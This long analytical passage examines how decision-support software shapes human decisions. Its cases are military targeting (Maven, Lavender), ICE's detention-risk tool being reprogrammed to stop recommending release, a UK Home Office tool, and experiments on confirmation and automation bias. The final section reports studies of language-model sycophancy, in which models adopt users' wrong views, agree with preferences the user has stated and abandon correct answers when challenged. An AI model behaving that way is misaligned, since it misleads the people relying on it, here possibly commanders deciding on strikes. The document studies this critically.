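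The building's presence on an old list would not show that anyone had decided to attack it. An entry in the database marks a possible target, a war plan proposes striking it under certain conditions, and a commander still has to approve the strike. It is unclear who approved this one. No published account describes a commander who particularly wanted to hit this building, or an official who later cited Maven's output as the reason for the strike, so there is no good evidence that the output was used to justify a decision already made. Knowing when the building entered the database, the war plan and Maven's recommendations would narrow the possibilities considerably.

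The preference for a fast, large campaign is easier to see. Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, said AI tools could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. By July, he had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven could supply targets for that strategy, but the people who chose the strategy had to judge whether hitting more targets would win the war.

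### What CENTCOM changed afterwards

In March, after the strike, The Washington Post reported that the US was bringing in more analysts to vet targets as conditions in Iran changed. This would directly address old entries if the analysts look at recent imagery and have time to remove a target.

CENTCOM also restricted access to what its investigators had learned. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see the interviews with people involved in the strike, even though commanders still planning attacks could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. The sources also described wider use of classification to keep planning details from other parts of the military. Two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper asking for the findings and an account of what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a recurrence.

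Some targeting experts hope that better-connected databases and more AI will help. According to The Decoder, software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Because the map is separate from the military's database, this check could catch an outdated entry, whereas checking against a copy of that entry could not. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so do not get them. If the reports about the bypassed warnings are accurate, CENTCOM would also need a rule that stops a strike until someone resolves the mismatch.

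## Have security agencies tuned a system to give the answer they wanted?

The messages and settings that could explain how Lavender or Maven came to recommend a particular target are secret. In US immigration enforcement, lawsuits and records requests have made public many of the equivalent documents for a decision-support system called the Risk Classification Assessment. It advises Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers on whether people they arrest should be detained during their deportation cases. The documents include an email explaining why ICE changed what the system could recommend.

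### A tool meant to reduce detention

The program began as a reform after a 2009 ICE study recommended a risk assessment that would give priority to serious threats to public safety, as Koulish (2018) recounts in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*. ICE introduced it in 2012 and 2013. Officers ask the arrested person dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more, according to the lawsuit *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The program gives points for factors such as criminal record and how the person entered the country, and rates the person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public as low, medium or high. Hellerstein, a federal judge in New York, writes in *Velesaca v. Wolf* that the program could originally recommend release, release on bond (a money deposit), detention without bond, or referral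 to a supervisor. Supervisors could override the program but had to enter an explanation.

Security agencies have often done this. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of its scoring program. Under one early version, officers objected to about 33% of low-danger ratings and 18% of high-danger ones, so on the whole they wanted more detention than the program recommended. In January 2014 ICE told its field offices that it was bringing the scoring closer to "actual Detain/Release decisions", so that supervisors would need to override it less. One change gave more weight to criminal records, and fewer people then got a low score. Overrides fell from nearly 22% in the first year to 7.6% after the 2014 changes, according to an official review summarised by Boing Boing (2018).

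The approval rate rose from 78% to 92% largely because ICE had edited the software to agree with the officers. Someone who didn't know about the edits might have concluded that officers were starting to defer to the software. The edits don't explain the whole rise, because objections to one early version fell from 30% to about 15% in a year while its scoring stayed the same.

The officers may have known things that the program left out, so moving the scores towards their decisions could have improved it. But agreement with the officers cannot show whether they were right. A better test would have been to follow the people ICE released and count how many missed hearings or committed crimes.

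ICE's tuning was well under way before Donald Trump became president. In February 2015 it replaced most of the factors for flight risk with the Obama administration's enforcement priorities, such as whether a person had entered the country since the start of 2014. It made the scoring more lenient in one respect, by no longer counting minor traffic offences as a sign of danger. Koulish and Calvo argue that the program could no longer measure true risk after these edits. ICE also removed the option of recommending bond that year, according to The Intercept (2020).

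### The change of June 2017

On 25 January 2017, Trump ordered immigration agencies to enforce the law against "all removable aliens". In a memo the next month, ICE told officers to grant release "sparingly". On 6 June, ICE told its field offices by email that the program would no longer recommend release, and that its recommendations "will now be compliant" with the president's orders. Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020), lawyers for people detained in New York, quote the email in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction*. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, gave the same reason publicly a year later, in a statement carried by Defense One (2018).

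The program could now recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, so news reports that it always recommended detention were slightly overstated. According to Vice, an ICE spokesman told Reuters that the program could still advise on bond. This conflicts with the court record, in which an ICE official's testimony supports the lawyers' claim that "detain" was the only substantive recommendation left.

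ICE also appears to have changed the points for unlawful entry. Previously, people who entered after 2014 got 14 points, those who entered earlier got none, and those with an unknown entry date got one. After the change, all three groups got 14, and a total of 10 was enough for a high-risk rating.

According to ICE, Jose Velesaca, the first named plaintiff in the New York case, had entered unlawfully at an unknown date. That would have added one point to his score under the old rules, but under the new ones it was enough by itself to make him high-risk. He had also pleaded guilty to drink-driving twice, and an immigration judge later refused him bond because of the drink-driving. Detaining him may well have been reasonable, but a man with the same entry record and no convictions would also have been rated high-risk.

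### What happened to people rated low-risk

David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed ICE's data on its New York field office for the plaintiffs. The table uses the counts that Hellerstein quotes from this analysis.

| New York field office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released or given bond | 29% | under 2% |
| Low-risk people: released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
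| Low-risk people: given bond | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Low-risk people: detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

If the plaintiffs are right about the new points, the 322 people in the second period were rated low-risk under harsher scoring, so they should, if anything, have been safer to release than the earlier group.

The release rate had already fallen before June 2017, so the figures do not tie the whole change to that month. The office released or gave bond to around 40% of the people it arrested in 2013 and 2014, but the average for the longer period was 29%. Hellerstein did not think he needed to determine the exact date. According to a Reuters figure reported by NYCLU, a civil liberties group, the number of people with no criminal history whom ICE booked into detention nationally tripled from 2016 to 2017, to more than 43,000. This is weaker evidence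 about the program, because ICE was also expanding its enforcement and the program could still recommend release until June 2017.

ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. It pointed out that 2,108 of the New York office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with convictions or pending charges, and that more people across the country were missing their hearings after release. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not shown a sudden change in either around 2017, and that arrests of people without criminal records had gone up. In March 2020 he ordered the office to stop using any practice stricter than those in force before 6 June 2017. The order was preliminary, based on his finding that the plaintiffs would probably prove their case.

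### Why this is better evidence than an approval rate

The documents show the order of events, which can't be inferred from an approval rate. The president and ICE's leadership decided to detain more people, ICE then changed the program to fit that decision, and the program recommended detention more often. For the agency as a whole, the recommendations served almost entirely to justify a decision already made.

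An officer's agreement with the altered program also means very little. Suppose 10 of 100 arrested people would run away if released. If the program recommends detaining all 100, an officer who follows every recommendation agrees with it 100% of the time, even though it gives no help in finding the 10.

It's harder to say how much the recommendation influenced individual officers. According to Belsher and colleagues, an ICE official testified in November 2020 that the New York office still used the altered program and took its recommendation into account. Some officers may have deferred to it. The change also meant that officers had to give a reason for releasing someone against a recommendation to detain, whereas previously they had to give a reason for detaining someone against a recommendation to release.

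But ICE itself told the court that the program was increasingly referring cases to supervisors. In those cases it gave no view on detention, and yet the office still released almost nobody. This suggests that the recommendation had little influence. The officers also had preferences of their own. After their union endorsed Trump in September 2016, objections to low-danger ratings rose from an average of 26% to 53% within two days, although the program had not changed. (Koulish and Calvo's statistical model of the same weeks puts such objections at only about 7%, so the size of the jump is uncertain.)

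The practice also outlasted the administration that wrote the orders. ICE agreed in a 2022 settlement to consider release in each case. From then until February 2025, mostly under President Biden, the New York office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, according to Newsday. From January 2024 it released one person and set bond for no one, according to a motion summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Restoring the release option in the software might therefore not have changed much by itself. Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that ICE had breached the settlement. He ordered it to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day it failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

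### May an agency write its policy into a tool?

An agency could reply that none of this is improper. Elected governments set enforcement priorities, and putting them into software helps offices apply them consistently. The US Supreme Court has accepted that officials who must decide cases individually may still use "reasonable presumptions and generic rules". The Obama administration had written its own priorities into the same program.

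This is a good defence of having a policy, and even of having software that applies it. If the program had displayed "Policy: detain unless a supervisor objects", it would have been harsh but not misleading. Presenting the policy as a finding about a person is misleading, because a supervisor who reads "high risk" will assume that ICE has learned something about the detainee. Someone who crossed the border in 2003 and had lived quietly ever since could have gone from 0 points to 14 without doing anything new.

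In this respect the new points were worse than the missing option. With the option missing, an officer could still notice that the program recommended detention for someone it rated low-risk. The new points changed the rating itself, so the officer would have had to know the scoring rules to discount it.

ICE then relied on the program in court to deny that it had a blanket policy of detention, rather than to defend such a policy as lawful. It argued that a supervisor made each decision "after using a computerized risk assessment tool". By then the tool could not recommend release, so its use was poor evidence that anyone had considered release.

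### The British duty to explain a rejection

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends people for enforcement steps such as preparing their removal from the country. It applies fixed rules and does not learn from data. Caseworkers accept or reject each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the program's manuals and analysed them in *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator. Caseworkers who reject a recommendation must choose a reason from a menu, but those who accept one need not explain. For removals, caseworkers have 20 days to change a rejection and five to change an acceptance.

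Making it slightly more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it can raise the acceptance rate if caseworkers are often unsure. Suppose a caseworker thinks that 70 out of 100 recommendations are clearly right, 10 are clearly wrong and 20 are doubtful. If accepting and rejecting take the same effort and she rejects half of the doubtful ones, she accepts 80. If she has to give a reason only when she rejects, and she accepts all the doubtful ones to save time, she accepts 90. The recommendations are no better, and the file contains no reasons for the 90 acceptances, so a reviewer cannot tell which ones she checked.

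According to the manuals, the reasons help to find faults in the rules or the data. This is sensible, but it works only for faults that a caseworker notices and acts on.

The Home Office says that it sets no targets for accepting recommendations, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that an acceptance has no effect until someone enters the action in another system. The ICO accepted this account in its *Decision notice* (2024), though that case was about whether the Home Office could keep parts of the manuals secret. Because of the extra step, accepting a recommendation can also create work, which might offset some of the incentive to accept. The manuals show that the incentive exists, but measuring its effect would require acceptance rates with and without the duty to explain.

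Managers can also filter the list by nationality, and a Home Office assessment describes using filters to find people for charter flights. This is reasonable if a flight goes to only one country. But a caseworker who sees a name near the top of the list may think the case is urgent, when the name is there because a manager was looking for people to put on a flight.

The Home Office has since turned to newer AI tools. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two of them. One, which was due to start in January 2026, summarises asylum cases, and the other searches policy documents. A summary that leaves out a fact can affect a decision even if it doesn't recommend anything.

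Requiring reasons for both answers would remove the asymmetry, but ICE's experience suggests that this is not enough when officials have already made up their minds. After the 2020 injunction, New York officers had to record their reasoning on a worksheet, but the office still released very few people. The plaintiffs' lawyers found factual errors in the worksheets, and an ICE official testified that nobody was assigned to review them.

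### What carries over to lethal targeting

Somebody can change a targeting system's weights and thresholds for the same reason. Israeli officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold because they had run short of targets, so more people qualified without any new evidence about them. Much the same happened with ICE's points for unlawful entry. The duty to explain could matter even more in a strike cell, because an officer with 20 seconds for each name has time to approve it but probably not to write down a reason for rejecting it.

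The ICE email is not evidence that any army did the same, and no comparable message about Lavender or Maven is publicly known. Even at a low threshold, a targeting system still lists some people and not others, whereas ICE's program had stopped recommending release for anyone.

Outsiders can also check detention decisions in ways that are rarely possible for strikes. ICE assessed the people it released as well as those it detained, so Hausman could compare similar people before and after the change. Immigration judges provide another check, which is impossible for someone killed in a strike. The plaintiffs said that about 40% of the people ICE detained won release on bond once they had a full bond hearing. This suggests that ICE was detaining many people it could have released, but it is not an error rate, because judges hear evidence that officers may not have had. ICE officers also usually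 had the person they meant to assess in front of them, so ICE's records are of little use for estimating how often a strike cell picks the wrong person.

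## Do people trust an AI because it agrees with them?

ICE edited its program until it agreed with officers more often, and officers then overrode it less. The records do not show whether officers also trusted the program more because it agreed with them. If people do trust software more when it agrees with them, it will rarely correct a commander who wants a bad strike, and it may make the commander more certain about the strike. Researchers have looked for this effect among police officers, psychologists and pathologists, but experiments with military personnel have mostly tested whether people follow a machine too readily or not readily enough.

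### Police officers and an escape route

In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three written scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help seal off the area by going to one of two locations. A mock AI system, similar to one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the suspect's escape route and recommended a location.

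The researchers had interviewed police officers to learn which location most of them would favour. For the cash-machine robbery, this was the location near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The researchers then randomly varied whether the system recommended that location or the other one, and whether it gave a short reason. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, and the table shows the averages across 294 responses.

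| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the usual police judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched the usual police judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Matching advice raised trust by about 0.4 points, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Explanations had no reliable effect, though a larger sample might have revealed a small one. Each extra point of trust in a recommendation was associated with about 28% higher odds that an officer would choose the recommended location.

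Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Their figures support a weaker claim, since officers rated their trust in even contradictory advice at nearly 5 out of 7. The experiment is also better evidence about trust than about influence. An officer who goes to the motorway after the AI recommends it may have been going there anyway. A comparison group that received no advice could have shown how many officers would have gone without the recommendation, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not bear on the hypotheses they had registered.

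Advice counted as "matching" if it agreed with what police officers generally think, even if the participant thought otherwise. If an officer expected the robbers to hide in the nearby town and the system recommended the motorway, the advice would still have counted as matching. Such cases probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

### Is it a bias to trust an adviser who agrees?

Even an unbiased person can have good reason to trust advice more when it matches their own view. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers will take the motorway. The officer thinks the software is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. If the software recommends the motorway, the chance that it is the good version rises from 50% to about 60%. If it recommends the other location, the chance falls to about 34%.

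Trusting an AI more when it agrees with you becomes confirmation bias when that trust rises or falls further than the evidence warrants, for example because an officer is right much less than 80% of the time. Selten and colleagues could not test this, because they measured which location officers chose, not whether the choice was right. Their result is consistent with bias, but also with officers sensibly relying on their knowledge of the job.

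The outcome may be the same in both cases. A commander who is sincerely but wrongly sure about a building will trust the software less when it disagrees, and the more confident the commander is, the less the software can do to correct the mistake.

### Stereotypes and professional pride

Selten and colleagues describe an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, published in 2022, in which decision-makers were more likely to trust AI advice when it matched their existing stereotypes, and the advice did not override those stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In targeting, a reviewer might accept the listing of a young man from a hostile district but question the listing of an elderly shopkeeper on the same evidence. The software would then influence decisions about some groups more than others, and an average across all targets would not show this difference.

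In *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar among 280 members of the public. Half played bank employees deciding who qualified for credit, and half played parole officers predicting who would reoffend. Each participant judged ten people, saw an AI's recommendation for each one and then decided again. In the credit task, one version of the AI approved 60% of men and 20% of women, while another approved 40% of both. The closer participants' initial approval rates were to the AI's, the fewer recommendations they overrode.

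Part of the explanation is that someone who approves the same people as the AI from the start has little to override, whatever they think of the software. Zipperling and colleagues also compared participants with the AI on the gap between approval rates for men and women, instead of the rates themselves. Participants whose gap was similar to the AI's did not reliably override it less in either task. The experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence that people accept an AI because it shares their prejudices. It does show why an even-handed program may not produce even-handed decisions, since participants whose gender gap differed from the AI's tended to make final decisions further from its pattern.

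Mental health professionals and psychology students responded to AI advice much as the Dutch police did. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, showed them descriptions of patients with assessments from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the AI more when it agreed with their initial diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of advice that disagreed with their own judgment.

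That scepticism would be justified if the experts were better than the software, but the participants had rated their own expertise. In decisions about strikes, the most experienced commanders may be the hardest for software to correct. Their scepticism would also protect against bad recommendations, so whether it helps depends on how often the software is right when it and the commander disagree.

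### When the AI repeats a person's mistake

The worst case is when the person and the software make the same mistake. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had at least 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with a real AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round they judged half of the images against a ten-second timer.

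The researchers focused on images that an expert had misjudged by more than five percentage points both times. They compared 78 cases where the AI was close to the expert's first estimate, and wrong in the same direction, with 139 cases where the AI was more than 15 points away.

| | AI close to the expert's first estimate | AI far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the AI (0 = none, 1 = all the way) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
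| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts gave contradictory advice only slightly less weight than advice closer to their own estimates. An expert who first said 40% and then saw the AI say 50% would typically have ended at about 45 or 46%. If the AI had said 70%, the expert would have ended at nearly 55%. Contradictory advice still changed the answer more, so these experts were not ignoring it.

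A statistical model of the same cases gives a larger difference. When the AI's estimate was close to the expert's own, the AI's had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's had 0.25. When the two were far apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. But the weights of two nearly equal numbers are hard to separate. Rosbach and colleagues also kept close cases only if the final answer was wrong in the same direction as the AI, and did not apply this filter to the distant ones. This could have made the AI look more influential in the close cases than it was.

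The gap in confidence is more worrying, because all of these answers were wrong. An expert with a confidence of 3.87 is presumably less likely to ask a colleague than one with 3.24. But the comparison is between different images, and experts may have felt surer about some of them before seeing any advice. The researchers reported the averages without testing the difference between them.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors judged whether patients' ear infections would recur. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost no doctor changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The doctors had already made these errors, so the AI did not necessarily cause them, but it did not help correct them. A second opinion from someone who had made different mistakes might have helped.

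Experts moved further towards the AI when a timer was running (an average of 0.55, compared with 0.49 without it), and how close the AI was to their own estimate mattered slightly less. The researchers had expected hurried experts to hold more tightly to their first view. If strike cells work in the same way, an officer with 20 seconds to review a name would be more inclined to defer to the AI than a commander with a week to think, who would be more inclined to look for agreement. The sample was small, though, and experts could still answer after the timer ran out.

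### Cadets identifying aircraft

Political scientists who study military AI have worried mainly about automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice attempts, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

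After each answer, participants usually received advice. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. The published error rates cover the easier half of the rounds, in which participants could see all the identifying features well enough to check the advice themselves.

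| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is about twice as high as the second because the percentages have different denominators. The 516 and 1,592 rounds appear to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580. But participants could follow wrong advice only in the rounds where the advice was wrong. If that was half of them, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 rounds, or 7.8%, and civilians in 143 of about 796, or 18.0%. These rates are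 very close to the adjusted ones, so adjusting for age, sex and similar factors seems to have made little difference.

The higher figures are the better guide to what would happen when a system makes a mistake. At 8.3%, roughly one wrong recommendation in 12 would have changed a cadet's answer, compared with one in 26 at the lower figures.

If the same correction is applied, about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, and the cadets did not switch in 229 of them, or 89%. In most of those 229 rounds they probably had no reason to switch, because their first answer was already right. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, and at that rate they would have been right in about 199 of the 258 rounds before seeing the advice. Kahn and colleagues label all 229 cases "algorithm aversion", which probably includes many cadets who already agreed with the AI. They acknowledge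 that the measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

The civilians' practice score was 52%, about what guessing would produce, so they had many more mistakes for the AI to correct. The groups may therefore differ despite their nearly identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1%.

Cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to whether the adviser had been through testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Military training may explain this, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task, knew more about AI and took part three years later, when AI tools were much more common.

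### Soldiers deciding whether to strike

Two other military experiments tested something closer to a decision to use force. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to operate a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each trainee watched 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly troops with an object such as a rifle, camera or phone. They were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those produced by image recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

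The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees made the right decision, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. In most versions of the task, the object the stranger was holding mattered far more than the label. The researchers had warned participants that labels might be wrong, and participants could see the object for themselves. An officer who reads a score on a screen can't see the phone records and other data it summarises.

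The largest military experiment used a replica of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

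This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers find a recommendation more convincing just because a computer produced it. Lindsay's remark about the "aura" of the analysts' diagrams in Anbar had made that idea seem plausible. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) explains that earlier psychology experiments had mixed results. In some, people discounted an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than the human alternative. In others, laypeople gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

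Officers can trust software less than a colleague and still trust it too much. Suppose half of all recommended strikes are unsound, and officers approve 90% of a human analyst's recommendations and 80% of the software's. They trust the analyst more, but they still approve far too many strikes from both. Only a test with planted errors would reveal this.

The finding about detailed information seems to conflict with the Dutch police experiment, in which explanations had no reliable effect. This may be because the explanations were different. The Dutch officers got one-sentence explanations, such as that robbers often flee by motorway, which most of them already knew. The Israeli personnel got more detail about the case itself, which may have given them something to assess. But more approvals don't necessarily mean better decisions. Selten and colleagues cite research in which explanations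 persuaded people to follow wrong advice.

Lushenko's surveys come closest to sampling the people who would command a campaign. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can work out which features matter. The officers' trust depended on technical, operational and oversight features. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reports similar findings on service members' willingness to work with AI-enabled weapons. These surveys measured what officers want from a system in principle, so they don't show what an officer does when a system contradicts a plan.

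### How both sets of results can be true

The civilian experiments seem to show people embracing AI that agrees with them, and the military ones seem to show people resisting AI. Both results could come from people sticking to their first judgment. Suppose an analyst judges 100 buildings and never changes her mind, and the software agrees with her about 70 of them. A researcher who looks at all 100 will see that she accepted every recommendation that matched her judgment and rejected every one that didn't, and may call this confirmation bias. A researcher who looks only at the 30 disagreements will see her reject the software every time, and may call it algorithm aversion. But the software had no influence on her answers, and she may have no opinion of it at all.

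Her 70 matches could be independent agreement or ratification, and neither researcher could tell which without knowing how she treats a building when the evidence is bad.

Most people in these experiments changed their minds sometimes, so the analyst is an extreme case. But most of the results fit the idea that people are like her to a lesser degree, starting with considerable confidence in their own judgment and giving it up reluctantly. The time-pressure result is the main exception, but it also fits if people are less confident when they have to hurry.

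Counting switches also misses any effect agreement has on confidence. The aircraft experiment allowed only two answers, so wrong advice either contradicted a right answer or repeated a wrong one. A cadet who mistook an enemy aircraft for a friendly one and then got the same answer from the AI had no reason to switch, so this would not count as automation bias. If cadets were wrong about 23% of the time, as they were during practice, the AI repeated their mistake in about 59 rounds, compared with the 20 in which they switched to a wrong answer. The cadets would have made those 59 mistakes without the AI, but its agreement may have made them more confident in their answers.

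Greater confidence can change a decision even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose a commander is 70% sure that a building is a headquarters and will order a strike only at 85%. The software, which is right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the commander's staff, also identifies the building as a headquarters. The commander should now be about 90% sure, and orders the strike because of the recommendation. An experiment that recorded only the commander's best guess would miss this influence, because the guess was "headquarters" both before and after.

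The jump to 90% is justified only if the software's mistakes are independent of the staff's. If the software learned from the staff's own labels, or copied an old entry from their database, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab, its agreement adds little or no evidence, and the commander should stay near 70%. None of the experiments tested whether people notice this difference.

Researchers can measure the effect by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice. Zipperling and colleagues did this, although their main analysis was about fairness and overriding. Rosbach and colleagues also collected confidence ratings in both rounds. In either study, comparing how much confidence rose when the AI agreed with a right answer and when it agreed with a wrong one would be more useful for understanding ratification than another count of how often people switched answers.

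### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments studied commanders making real decisions about strikes. The West Point cadets volunteered through an introductory international relations course for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The Israeli personnel worked with a realistic replica, but nobody died if they approved a bad strike, and no superior was waiting for more targets. Real stakes might make people more careful, but they might also make people want the software to be right, particularly if they have just lost colleagues in an attack.

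Rank is also missing, because participants judged the advice alone. A lieutenant reviewing a recommendation may know that the colonel wants the strike. If the software recommends it too, the lieutenant would have to reject the recommendation and disagree with the colonel to oppose the strike. If the software does not recommend it, the lieutenant can point to that, which might be easier than raising a personal objection. Both effects are plausible, and an experiment could test them fairly easily by telling some participants what a senior officer prefers.

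The biggest gap in the evidence concerns choices that someone has already announced. The cadets saw their first answer again before deciding whether to change it, which may have discouraged them from switching, but nobody else was depending on that answer. A commander who has told the staff about a target and assigned aircraft to it has to explain any change of mind. This would probably make contradictory advice less welcome and agreement more persuasive, but that is a guess based on how people behave under less pressure.

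Organisations can also make an individual's tendencies nearly irrelevant. A cadet who resists 11 wrong recommendations out of 12 when free to choose might approve all 12 under an instruction like the one Lavender's users described. Kahn and colleagues suggest that researchers could study the effect of such instructions through experiments with whole teams.

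## Can a language model argue for whatever the commander prefers?

In the experiments on advice, researchers mostly controlled what the AI recommended. An officer who consults a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers in ordinary prose, partly shapes the recommendation by choosing the question. Changing a classifier's recommendations takes more effort. Israeli officers who wanted more names from Lavender had to lower a threshold that applied to everyone, and ICE had to change its scoring for the whole agency. With a language model, an officer can reword a question about one building without changing anything else.

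The officer can also ask again if the first answer is unwelcome, and the model writes the reasons along with the recommendation. In Anbar, analysts spent hours making slides to argue for a raid. A language model can draft a similar case for or against the raid in seconds.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tailor its answers to the user's apparent view, even when that view is wrong. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 models 42,000 factual questions, first without and then with a user's opinion attached. The models got about 57% right without an opinion, but 28% when the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong.

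That wording may exaggerate the problem, because a model could reasonably read it as a request to repeat the group's opinion. The next most damaging wording, which attributed the wrong answer to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points. Results changed little when users claimed expertise or said they would be evaluating the response. The study didn't test military rank, but if the same holds in a headquarters, a colonel's opinion would sway the model about as much as a lieutenant's. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often, so the biggest commercial models may do better than these averages.

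In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 20 everyday choices such as coffee or tea. When the user asked whether one option was the better choice, the answer was yes 48% of the time. When the user first wrote "I've settled on" that option, the share of yes answers rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

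Many newer models agreed less often when the user ended with "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" but rose by 48 with "I've settled on it". An army that tested this model only with "right?" would conclude that it resists pressure from users.

The two studies seem to disagree about users who sound unsure. Seo and colleagues found that "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive wording, whereas Parikh found that "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model. This may be because Parikh's questions had no correct answer, and it is easy to agree with a tentative preference, such as one for coffee. Telling officers to sound tentative would therefore not reliably stop a model from agreeing with them.

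Staff probably do better not to tell the model their view at all. Britain's AI Security Institute found almost no sycophancy when users asked questions, but a 24-percentage-point gap when they put the same claim as a statement, according to TechTarget. Even a neutral question may not be enough if the file is named "enemy headquarters", because the model can infer the staff's view from the name.

Agreement from a chatbot can also make people surer of themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth", as quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. The added confidence could lead a hesitant commander to order a strike.

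### Asking again

An officer who dislikes a model's answer can object, and the model may change it. *A Rational Analysis* cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. In most of the sycophantic cases the model did not replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but the user's objection would have affected it the same way whether or not the user was right.

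Asking the same question again can also produce a different answer, because chatbots usually generate text partly at random. Seo and colleagues turned this randomness off, and repeated runs on a sample of questions gave identical answers. A military system could also run without it, but officers could still reword the question.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

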